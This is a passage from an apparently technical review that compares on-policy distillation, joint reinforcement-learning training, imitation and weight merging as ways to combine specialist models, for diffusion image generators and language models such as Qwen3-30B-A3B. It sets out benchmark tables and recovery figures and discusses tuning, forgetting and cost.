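| Flow-OPD student | 0.92 | 0.94 | 23.43 | 23.13 | 0.304 | 0.333 |
| DiffusionOPD student | 0.95 | 0.95 | 22.72 | 23.95 | 0.268 | 0.373 |
| DiffusionNFT, several rewards | 0.93 | 0.92 | 23.67 | 23.18 | 0.321 | 0.348 |
| Self-OPD | 0.97 | 0.96 | 23.87 | 23.39 | 0.321 | 0.342 |

The DiffusionOPD student makes the most appealing pictures for general prompts. On sign and object prompts, its PickScore is about the same as the starting model's and its HPSv2 score is lower. This is because each prompt goes to only one teacher, and the text and layout teachers never trained on a preference reward. The student learned all three skills, but it does not use its aesthetic skill on the other teachers' prompts. The Flow-OPD student, whose anchor guides it on every prompt, improved on both preference scores for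 the task prompts.

Zhang and colleagues regard quality on the task prompts as the main test, and Self-OPD was trained directly on it. For a developer who wants each kind of prompt handled as its own specialist would handle it, the general prompts matter more, and the DiffusionOPD student does better on them.

A Self-OPD run from the original model matched the DiffusionOPD student on OCR after about 62 hours and on GenEval after about 90. When Zhang and colleagues first trained a GenEval specialist for 27 hours and an OCR specialist for 37, the joint run that followed matched both scores in about 11 hours. These three runs took about 75 hours in total, compared with 177 for the whole DiffusionOPD procedure. But the 177 hours include 86 for an aesthetics specialist that gives the better result on general prompts. The 177-hour figure also comes from Li and colleagues' paper, so the hardware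 may differ.

### Four specialists, one fast student

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying and Improving On-Policy Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion*, used distillation both to combine specialist models and to make the generator faster. Their student generates a picture in 4 steps, while the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium takes 28. The student learned from four teachers, specialised in CLIPScore, GenEval, OCR and PickScore respectively, and the category of each prompt determined which teacher was used. For comparison, they also trained a 4-step student from each teacher alone and one from the original model.

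| Model | GenEval | OCR | PickScore | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, 28 steps | 0.628 | 0.581 | 21.76 | 0.284 |
| Student of the original model | 0.615 | 0.302 | 21.60 | 0.274 |
| Student of that metric's specialist | 0.739 | 0.594 | 22.81 | 0.301 |
| Student of all four specialists | 0.729 | 0.595 | 22.56 | 0.285 |

The combined student beat the original model on all four scores with a seventh of the steps. Measured against the student of the original model, it recovered 92% of the single-specialist gain on GenEval, all of it on OCR, 79% on PickScore and 40% on CLIPScore. Distillation can therefore leave a large gap on one reward even when each prompt has a single teacher. The CLIPScore shortfall may come from interference or from training on too few prompts from the CLIPScore teacher.

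### Gains and losses within GenEval

A single average can also hide skills that a model lost within its training task. In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (2026) looked for such losses in the public Flow-GRPO model for GenEval. They generated 32 pictures for each of the 553 test prompts before and after training, using the same random noise, and required the exact number of objects.

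Training with the KL penalty caused almost no forgetting. The success rate fell by more than 0.1 on only one prompt, and it stayed at 0.96 or above on the 24 prompts that the starting model always solved. Without the penalty, the success rate fell by more than 0.1 on ten prompts. On one of these, "a white sandwich", it dropped from 0.28 to 0.03, while the model trained with the penalty reached 0.84.

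The main loss was variety. A measure of how much images generated from the same prompt differ fell by a third, from 0.36 to 0.24. The disappearance of varied mistakes accounts for part of this drop.

The gains were uneven. The success rate on spatial relations, such as "a cup left of an umbrella", rose from 16% to 94%. On most other skills, the starting model could already produce a correct picture within a few attempts, and training mainly made correct pictures more frequent. Zhang and Liu also trained their own adapter for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on relation prompts alone, in one run with a small training budget. On prompts whose objects had both appeared in training, its success rate was 17% at the start, 24% after 26,000 pictures and 53% after 78,000.

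Learning of this kind starts slowly and needs many samples, so a joint run that splits its images among several tasks may end before spatial relations improve much. That could explain part of the 0.73 in Fang and colleagues' joint run. Scoring the run separately on relations, counting and colours would test this.

### Reworded prompts and human judges

Most gaps between the best combined models are a few points or less, and rewording the prompts can change scores by more than that. Wang and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the GenEval prompts without changing their meaning. The starting model, Stable Diffusion 3, improved from 0.58 to 0.63, but Flow-GRPO's model fell from 0.92 to 0.81 and DiffusionNFT's from 0.88 to 0.77, because both had adapted partly to the wording of the training prompts. This 11-point drop is larger than the spread among Li and colleagues' combined models,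 which scored from 0.89 to 0.96, so a comparison on reworded prompts could rank them differently.

Preference scores have a similar weakness. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) reports a human evaluation in which training Stable Diffusion 3 on PickScore made its images more attractive but lowered their quality, while training on OCR made them match the prompt better but look less attractive. The main comparisons of joint training, sequential training and distillation on image models rely on automatic scores, including several that were also used as training rewards.

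## Comparisons on language models

Programs can check the answers on many language benchmarks, so comparisons of language models depend less on preference scores than comparisons of image generators do. The results still conflict. In June 2026, Ma and colleagues reported that distilling specialist models into one student model beat joint training, imitation, weight merging and sequential training. In October, Xie and colleagues, at Apple and Duke University, tuned each distillation method separately and found that on-policy distillation did not consistently beat imitation. Joint training did about as well as either method in their experiments.

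### Three domains and one 30-billion-parameter model

Ma and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters, with about 3 billion active for each token. They first fine-tuned it on examples from mathematics, instruction following and software engineering, and every method started from the fine-tuned model. The specialists, the joint run and the sequential run all used GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt.

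The table shows the average benchmark score for each domain, in per cent. The benchmarks were AIME 2025 and 2026 for mathematics, IFBench and IFEval for instruction following, and SWE-bench Verified for software engineering. The last two columns show recovery under the two formulas described earlier. Ma and colleagues report the mean over domains, and the ratio of sums is calculated from their scores.

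| Model | Mathematics | Instructions | Software | Mean recovery | Ratio of sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0 | 63.4 | 35.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Specialist for each domain | 59.2 | 87.0 | 51.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Distilled student (MOPD) | 58.4 | 85.9 | 50.4 | 0.937 | 0.943 |
| Joint training | 58.2 | 84.8 | 48.8 | 0.882 | 0.893 |
| Merging, sum of updates | 56.7 | 87.0 | 48.8 | 0.857 | 0.909 |
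| Imitation of specialists' outputs | 57.5 | 87.2 | 45.8 | 0.824 | 0.896 |
| Sequential training | 55.2 | 86.5 | 47.8 | 0.775 | 0.847 |
| Merging, average of weights | 53.7 | 71.3 | 39.6 | 0.328 | 0.333 |

The distilled student ranks first under both formulas, but joint training drops from second on the mean to behind merging and imitation on the ratio. Instruction following accounts for 58% of the specialists' total gain, so the ratio favours methods that do well there. Joint training's raw scores were below the specialists' by 1.0 points in mathematics, 2.2 in instruction following and 2.4 in software engineering.

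### A lead of eight software tasks

The distilled student and the joint model scored within 0.2 points of each other in mathematics. In software engineering, the student solved 252 of the 500 tasks and the joint model solved 244. Because headroom in that domain was small, those eight tasks account for 0.035 of the student's overall lead of 0.055. Each model attempted each task once, and the 1.6-point gap is smaller than the standard error of about 2.2 points noted earlier.

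The rest of the lead comes mostly from instruction following, where each model also answered every question once. The student scored 2.9 points higher on the 300 prompts of IFBench and 0.7 lower on IFEval. The standard error on IFBench is about 2.4 points, so that lead is uncertain too. Ma and colleagues report one score per method, with no spread across repeated training runs. Their results are consistent with either a small advantage for distillation or none.

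They also list a single learning rate and batch size for joint training and describe no search for better ones. The sequential run reused the specialists' settings. Better tuning might have narrowed the gap for the joint run, although it would probably have helped distillation too.

### Where the sequential run lost ground

The sequential run trained the model on instruction following, then mathematics, then software engineering. The model's mathematics accuracy fell during the software stage, which is direct evidence of forgetting. By the end, it had kept only 57% of the mathematics specialist's gain, but 98% of the instruction-following specialist's gain, despite two later stages of training.

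Ma and colleagues plot the fall in mathematics without stating its size, so it is unclear how much of the four-point gap to the specialist was forgetting and how much the model never learned. The software stage came last, so forgetting cannot explain why the model finished 3.4 points below the software specialist. Either the earlier stages had left it a worse starting point or the gap is partly noise. Nemotron-Cascade also put software repair last, and its final score on each of the five benchmarks was at most 2.2 points below its best earlier score.

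### Counting the specialists' samples

Ma and colleagues describe distillation as much more sample-efficient than joint training. The student levelled off after about 30,000 samples in software engineering and fewer in instruction following, whereas the joint run used 150,000 to 180,000 per domain. The student's figures exclude the samples used to train the specialists.

Training the specialists took about 175,000 rollouts each for mathematics and instruction following and 150,000 for software engineering. The total of about 500,000 was similar to the joint run's. Software engineering made up 30% of each distillation batch, so reaching 30,000 software samples takes about 100,000 samples in total. If mathematics performance also levels off by then, the whole procedure takes about 600,000 rollouts, a fifth more than joint training. Distillation saves samples only for a developer who already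 has the specialists.

The second round of specialists and distillation raised mean recovery from 0.937 to 0.986. The joint run got no comparable extra training, so this result does not show how the two methods compare given equal amounts of training.

### Four smaller models, tuned separately

Xie and colleagues used four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen3-1.7B, Ministral-3-3B, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-8B). The first of two task sets covered mathematics, instruction following and writing database queries. The second had three agent tasks, in which a model acts in a simulated household, shops in an online store or queries a database. They trained specialists for each model and compared four ways to pass the specialists' skills to one student.

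- In imitation, the student trains on the specialists' successful outputs.
- In soft-label distillation, it reads the same outputs but learns to match the specialist's probabilities for every possible next token.
- In offline MOPD, the student writes its own replies, but each one continues a recorded history of the specialist's earlier turns.
- In MOPD, the student generates everything itself, including all its actions in the simulated environments.

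They tried up to five learning rates for each method, model and task set, chose the best on separate validation data, and repeated the final training with three random seeds. The two off-policy methods (imitation and soft-label distillation) typically needed learning rates about five times as high as the two methods that use the student's own replies, so a shared rate would have disadvantaged one pair.

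The table summarises recovery, in per cent, over the eight combinations of model and task set. The last column is the average change in score on benchmarks outside the training tasks.

| Method | Lowest recovery | Highest recovery | Mean recovery | Untrained benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 92.3 | 103.5 | 98.6 | −1.1 |
| MOPD | 95.9 | 99.3 | 97.4 | −2.5 |
| Imitation | 94.7 | 99.0 | 97.0 | −3.6 |
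| Soft-label distillation | 93.3 | 98.4 | 97.0 | −4.0 |
| Offline MOPD | 94.8 | 98.7 | 96.6 | −3.3 |
| Best weight merge | 77.6 | 101.8 | 92.3 | −2.7 |

Joint training recovered the most on average and did the least harm to untrained abilities. It beat MOPD in five of the eight combinations and lost by 3.8 to 5.2 points in the other three, all on the two smallest models. Xie and colleagues treat joint training as a reference point and do not describe how they tuned it or how much computation it used, so the table does not show which method performs best for a fixed amount of computation.

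Weight merging performed close to the other methods on the mixed task set, where it averaged 96.6%, but reached only 87.9% on the three agent tasks. It was also sensitive to the weight given to each specialist. For Qwen3-8B on the mixed set, raising the weight of the mathematics update from 1.3 to 1.6 made the merged model worse at mathematics than the starting model. Merging takes minutes, but finding merging weights that work requires testing many merged models.

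### The cost of imitation and of distillation

For Qwen3-8B, MOPD took 383 GPU-hours on the mixed tasks (14.8 times as much as imitation) and 416 on the agent tasks (23.1 times as much). Generating the student's own outputs took about 90% of that time. The specialists' scoring took less than 3%, which agrees with Ma and colleagues' finding that the teachers add almost no time.

Xie and colleagues don't count the step of generating the specialists' outputs, which imitation needs and MOPD does not. Counting this step cuts the first ratio by about a third and the second by more than two thirds.

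| Task set | Imitation, training only | Generating the specialists' outputs | MOPD | Ratio with generation | Ratio without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 25.9 | 13.6 | 383.3 | 9.7 | 14.8 |
| Agents | 18.0 | 45.3 | 415.8 | 6.6 | 23.1 |

A developer can reuse the stored outputs in every later run. If five runs with different learning rates share them, the ratios rise to about 13 and 15. All of these figures exclude the reinforcement learning that produced the specialists, which both methods need.

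### Why imitation can keep up

Imitation's main weakness is that the student's own errors can take it into situations it never practised. Xie and colleagues prove a limit on how far its success rate can then differ from the specialist's. Let $P_T$ and $P_\theta$ be the specialist's and the student's distributions over complete outputs, and let $S_T$ and $S_\theta$ be their success rates on a prompt. Then
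$$|S_T - S_\theta| \le \sqrt{\tfrac12\,\min\big\{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_T\,\|\,P_\theta),\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\theta\,\|\,P_T)\big\}}$$
Soft-label distillation minimises the first divergence, as does imitation up to a constant, and MOPD minimises the second. Each divergence is the sum of the losses over all tokens in an output. If the sum is 0.02 nats, the success rates differ by at most 10 percentage points, whichever method the developer used.

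The guarantee is useful only if the student matches its teacher very closely. A sum of 0.02 over a 1,000-token reply is an average of 0.00002 nats per token. Ma and colleagues' student began distillation about 0.04 nats per token away from its mathematics teacher, or 40 nats over such a reply, and at that distance the formula allows any success rate. The proof also applies to training on all the specialist's outputs, whereas Xie and colleagues kept only the successful ones. The proof therefore explains why imitation has no built-in disadvantage when the student can match its teacher closely, but experiments are needed to find out whether training gets that close.

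### Published comparisons, run again

Xie and colleagues reran the baselines of four published comparisons between imitation and on-policy distillation. They tuned both methods' learning rates and trained the imitation baseline on successful teacher outputs. One of the four was Gao and colleagues' *Open-MOPD*, described earlier. The others, SKD, TCOD and ReOPD, each distil one larger teacher into a smaller student. The scores come from different benchmarks, so they are comparable only within each row.

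| Study | Imitation, published | On-policy, published | Imitation, rerun | On-policy, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-MOPD | 25.7 | 31.2 | 32.1 | 32.6 |
| SKD | 18.7 | 25.3 | 22.3 | 25.1 |
| TCOD | 28.8 | 63.1 | 75.2 | 78.0 |
| ReOPD | 45.0 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.7 |

On-policy distillation still leads in every row, but its lead shrinks from 5.5–34.3 points to 0.1–2.8 points. Much of the change in TCOD came from the training format. The usual software for training on conversations scores only the model's last message, while Xie and colleagues trained on every action in an episode. SKD's released code also trained the imitation baseline to reproduce the prompt.

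In *Open-MOPD*, tuning alone raised the imitation score from 23.8 to 25.1. The score reached 32.1 with different data and a different training budget. The original baseline was trained on unfiltered outputs from other models, and the rerun used successful outputs from the specialists. Imitation still trailed by 2.6 points in instruction following, the domain Gao and colleagues had worked hardest to protect.

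In their reruns of three of the four studies, Xie and colleagues chose settings on the same benchmarks they report, which tends to inflate both methods' scores. They did not rerun Ma and colleagues' experiment or the joint baseline in *Open-MOPD*, so the table provides little evidence about joint training.

Filtering may also matter for Ma and colleagues' imitation result. They describe their baseline as training on the specialists' outputs and mention no filter. In Xie and colleagues' main experiments, keeping only successful outputs raised imitation's recovery by 6.5 points on the mixed tasks and 7.0 on the agent tasks, but raised MOPD's by at most 1.6. Recovery for Ma and colleagues' baseline was 11 points below the distilled student's, so filtering and tuning together might close most of that gap.

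### Larger teachers

Using a larger specialist might favour on-policy distillation, because its outputs differ more from what the student would write. Xie and colleagues tested this by teaching the 1.7-billion-parameter student from 8-billion-parameter specialists. Recovery is the share of the specialists' gains over the small starting model that the student achieved. The other columns give the average change on untrained benchmarks, in points.

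| Method | Recovery, mixed tasks | Untrained benchmarks | Recovery, agent tasks | Untrained benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 92.5 | −9.2 | 99.3 | −14.8 |
| Soft-label distillation | 88.6 | −8.4 | 93.0 | −11.7 |
| Offline MOPD | 80.9 | −3.0 | 78.9 | −1.1 |
| MOPD | 77.4 | −2.3 | 73.3 | −3.3 |

The student learned far more of the new skills with imitation than with the reverse KL, but it also forgot far more of the old ones. This fits the losses described earlier, since imitation makes the student cover everything the specialist writes and the reverse KL does not. A developer who measured only the training tasks would choose imitation and might not notice a 15-point loss elsewhere.

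MOPD broke down when Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, but it did not break down in Xie and colleagues' experiment. Both experiments used Qwen3 models of different sizes as teacher and student. Xie and colleagues' teachers were less than five times the student's size, while Ma and colleagues' teacher was nearly eight times the student's size.

### Joint training that beats the specialists

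Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, trained an 8-billion-parameter base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, jointly on four kinds of puzzle. They included Knights and Knaves, in which the solver works out which characters are lying, and Countdown, in which the solver reaches a target number by arithmetic. The jointly trained model averaged 47.7%, compared with 44.7% for specialist models trained on one kind of puzzle each. The specialists were half its size, so this comparison does not show that joint training beats training on one task.

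Their single-task runs with the 8-billion-parameter model are a better basis for comparison. Scores for trained 8B models are averages over five checkpoints, so both faster learning and a higher final score raise them.

| Model | Knights and Knaves | Quantum Lock | String manipulation | Countdown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B starting model | 11.0 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 4B specialists | 57.5 | 46.6 | 32.0 | 42.5 | 44.7 |
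| 8B, one task per model | 54.2 | 36.2 | 35.5 | 41.3 | 41.8 |
| 8B, joint training | 64.9 | 43.9 | 35.9 | 46.0 | 47.7 |
| 8B, MOPD from the 4B specialists | 57.1 | 37.7 | 35.5 | 42.1 | 43.1 |
| 8B, reverse distillation | 80.7 | 59.7 | 39.7 | 55.0 | 58.8 |

The joint model also beat the single-task models of its own size on all four puzzles. The joint run lasted 300 updates and the single-task runs 150, but each joint batch gave only a quarter of its prompts to any one task. At each checkpoint the joint model had therefore seen about half as much data per task, so interference was negative. Twice as many update steps and skills shared between the puzzles may both have helped. The starting model solved only 3% to 11% of the puzzles, and practice on any one puzzle could teach it to lay out its reasoning and give an answer that the program accepts. With 200 test examples per task, the 11-point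 gain on Knights and Knaves is reliable, but the 0.4-point gain on string manipulation is not.

MOPD stopped near the level of its smaller teachers. Reverse distillation uses those teachers without making the student copy them. At each token, it replaces the student's own policy gradient $g$ with
$$\tilde g = g + \lambda\,\langle d, g\rangle\, d$$
where $d$ is the unit vector in the direction in which reinforcement learning changed the specialist teacher's scores for the possible next tokens. If $g = (3, 4)$, $d = (1, 0)$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the new gradient is $(4.5, 4)$, so the student moves faster along the specialist's direction. Because $d$ appears twice in the formula, $d = (-1, 0)$ gives the same result, so the method also speeds up a move that the reward supports but the specialist's change opposes. The specialist never supplies an update of its own, so the reward still determines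 where training stops.

With this change, joint training averaged 58.8% and beat the specialist on every puzzle. When all rollouts for a prompt earn the same reward, $g$ is zero and the specialist cannot help. This is the weakness of pass-or-fail rewards described earlier. Park and colleagues found the same limit with a smaller student whose answers were mostly invalid.

### Four agent tasks

Joint training worked less well on agent tasks. *Building Multi-Task Agentic LLMs via Two-Phase Distillation* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained specialist models on airline customer service, telecoms customer service, Sudoku and the code-breaking game Mastermind, then combined them by imitation, by on-policy distillation, or by imitation followed by on-policy distillation. The table shows the percentage chance that each Qwen3-8B model succeeds on all four of four attempts.

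| Model | Airline | Telecoms | Sudoku | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.5 | 44.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Specialist for each task | 33.6 | 67.8 | 73.7 | 38.7 |
| Imitation | 31.3 | 64.9 | 77.5 | 39.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 32.9 | 58.3 | 77.8 | 41.8 |
| Imitation, then distillation | 33.2 | 69.4 | 81.0 | 43.1 |
| Imitation, then joint training | 34.1 | 54.9 | 84.6 | 48.0 |

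The joint run started from the imitation student and gained 7 to 8 points on the two games, but its telecoms score fell by 10 points from 64.9. This is forgetting, because the model had the higher score before the run, and it happened even though the run still included telecoms prompts. The average over the four tasks does not show this loss, since the joint model still averaged more than the specialists, 55.4 compared with 53.5.

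This experiment tested joint training as a short finishing step. Each batch split only 16 prompts among four tasks, and the joint run had the same budget as the distillation stage, 30 updates. The run became unstable, and Wang and colleagues report its best checkpoint from before the collapse. A larger batch or a lower learning rate might have prevented the collapse.

On-policy distillation without imitation fell 9.5 points short on telecoms. This may be partly because the game specialists had skipped the supervised customer-service training that the student received, so the student and those specialists started from different models. When trained by imitation and then by 30 updates of distillation, the student came within half a point of every specialist or beat it.

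### Why imitating several specialists is harder than imitating one

When the student imitated a single specialist, it nearly matched that specialist on every task. The losses on telecoms appeared when it imitated all four specialists at once, and they reached 10.6 points in the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. Wang and colleagues explain this with a small example.

A prompt is either 0 or 1, and the model writes two digits. It earns the reward if the second digit equals the prompt. The model is too limited to look at the prompt when it writes the second digit, and has access only to the first digit. Two specialists each handle one prompt, and both write a random first digit. The specialist for prompt 0 then always writes 0, and the specialist for prompt 1 always writes 1.

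In the specialists' outputs, each first digit is followed by 0 as often as by 1, so a student that imitates both specialists learns to guess the second digit and is right half the time. It could be right every time by copying the prompt into the first digit and the first digit into the second. This solution has an infinite imitation loss because it never produces some of the specialists' outputs. Its reverse KL is finite because the right specialist could have written everything the student writes.

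On-policy distillation would also struggle in this example if the second digit could be any of thousands of symbols and the student began by choosing among them at random. The student would almost never write a 0 or a 1 for the teacher to reinforce. Training by imitation first teaches the student to use the right symbols, and distillation then teaches it one consistent way of choosing between them.

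To test the idea on real tasks, Wang and colleagues removed the 18% of tokens in the specialists' outputs to which their finished two-stage model assigned a lower probability than the specialists did. In a version with only the two customer-service tasks, plain imitation lost 9.9 points on telecoms, while imitation of the filtered text lost 0.8. The filter needs the finished model, so it can test the explanation but isn't a practical method.

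### Specialists that have moved far from the student

In most of these studies, the specialists began as copies of the student and changed only through reinforcement learning, which usually changes a model slightly. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), from the video company Kuaishou, combined six specialists that had also gone through large-scale supervised fine-tuning. The student was a version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with further pretraining. In the domain where the student and specialist were least similar, they shared only 69% of their 32 most likely next tokens.

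| Model | Average score | Recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 70.10 | 0 |
| Imitation of correct outputs | 70.48 | 10.7 |
| Ordinary MOPD | 71.17 | 30.0 |
| Best weight merge | 71.61 | 42.3 |
| Gao and colleagues' method | 72.57 | 69.2 |
| Full recipe | 73.57 | 97.0 |
| Specialists | 73.67 | 100 |

The recipe starts from the average of the weights of the student and all six specialists, which brings the student closer to every teacher. It uses prompts that a specialist solves and the student does not, gives each specialist equal weight in the loss, and adds a frozen copy of the merged starting model as a seventh teacher. The frozen copy protects against forgetting. Without it, the student kept drifting from its starting point, and recovery after the main distillation stage fell from 91.3% to 60.8%. Averaging the loss over all tokens instead, which favours tasks with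 long replies, was equally harmful.

The specialists scored only 3.57 points higher than the student on average, so an error of 0.36 points in the average score shifts recovery by 10 percentage points. Four of the six abilities also have only internal benchmarks. On a public set of five domains with a 4-billion-parameter model, the recipe recovered 97.5%, compared with 94.1% for the strongest earlier method.

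Imitation's weak result may also be due to the training settings. Liang and colleagues used their own learning rate of 0.000001, and the same number of updates, for every trained baseline. In Xie and colleagues' searches, the best rate for imitation was 2 to 20 times that. Distance between the specialists and the student probably makes consolidation harder, but this experiment may exaggerate how badly imitation copes with it. The experiment also doesn't include a joint run.

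### Why the studies disagree

Differences in tuning and data explain most of the disagreement over how imitation compares with on-policy distillation. Imitation did much worse where researchers used a shared learning rate, unfiltered outputs or a faulty training format, and the gap shrank when Xie and colleagues corrected these problems. Telecoms customer service is an exception, because some loss remained in every version when Wang and colleagues varied the amount and mixture of the imitation data.

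The dispute over joint training needs a different explanation, since neither Ma and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues describe searching for good joint settings. Random variation between training runs might explain it. On Xie and colleagues' mixed tasks, the recovery of their joint runs had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points across three seeds for three of the four models. Ma and colleagues report one score for each method, with distillation only 5.5 points ahead of joint training.

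Model size is a poor explanation. In Xie and colleagues' study, joint training trailed MOPD on the two smallest models but led on the two larger ones, which have 4 and 8 billion parameters. If size were the reason, joint training should have done even better on Ma and colleagues' model, which has 30 billion parameters. However, that model uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, so the comparison is imperfect.

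Differences between the tasks may matter more. Joint training helped on Park and colleagues' four puzzles, which probably share skills, and on the three related audio tasks described earlier. Ma and colleagues combined instruction following with software repair, which can take the model 50 turns and up to 65,536 tokens. Their joint run recovered least in software engineering. Long outputs can change how much each task counts in an update, but nobody has tested whether this caused the shortfall. Overlap between tasks doesn't fully explain the results, since Xie and colleagues' joint runs recovered 97.8% on their mixed tasks and 99.4% on their agent tasks.

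The size of a measured loss also depends on the score used. In the larger model that Wang and colleagues trained, imitation lowered the telecoms success rate by 4.8 points on a single attempt and by 10.6 points when four successes in a row were required, because repetition magnifies small losses of reliability. Recovery can also be misleading when the specialist's score is inflated. Xie and colleagues found that an instruction-following test set held out from the student's training data lay entirely within the specialist's training set. Using this test set would have raised the specialist's score by more than 40 points and made every student look far worse than it was.

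### Why laboratories train specialists anyway

Large laboratories already train specialists and then distil them into one model, although this dispute is unresolved. Besides the production models named earlier, Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) describes a 314-billion-parameter model that learned from seven teachers by on-policy distillation, and Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes merging experts in the same way for a 501-billion-parameter model. Some developers use imitation instead, including Microsoft for MAI-Thinking-1 and the makers of Step 3.5 Flash, according to Xie and colleagues.

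Ma and colleagues tested their method on Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters, using teachers for mathematics, code, instruction following, software engineering and tool use. The distilled model matched or beat the teachers on five of seven benchmarks. It fell short on IFBench (66.7 against 68.9) and SWE-bench Verified (73.4 against 74.2). They report no joint training run at this scale, which is understandable given the cost, so the result shows that distillation works but not that it works better than joint training.

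Ma and colleagues also argue that training specialists lets teams work independently. A mathematics team and a software team can develop their own rewards and test environments at the same time, without having to agree on an algorithm or a learning rate. If a reward turns out to be faulty, only that specialist's training has to restart, whereas a joint run has to restart on every task.

Suppose that mathematics works at the first attempt, instruction following needs two attempts and software engineering needs five, and that each attempt at one task takes one unit of compute. The specialists take 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 units, plus the distillation. A joint run that restarts from the beginning each time takes 3 units per attempt and needs at least five attempts, so it takes at least 15 units. If every task worked at the first attempt, the joint run would take 3 units and the specialists 3 plus the distillation.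 The advantage of specialists therefore depends on how often developers have to start again, which these experiments don't measure because their figures cover only the final runs.

Teachers can also be trained with different methods. In Motif 3, six of the seven teachers were trained with GRPO and the seventh, for software engineering, with supervised fine-tuning. Distillation works the same way for all of them because it needs only their predictions.

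Specialist models in production are often trained on several tasks. Motif Technologies trained its six reinforcement learning teachers on 13 domains with automatic checks, so some teachers must have covered several domains. Reflection groups software engineering, terminal use, mathematics and science, competitive programming, web search, professional work and general tool use under a single "agentic expert". Developers who distil specialists therefore still have to decide which tasks to train together and manage interference within each specialist.
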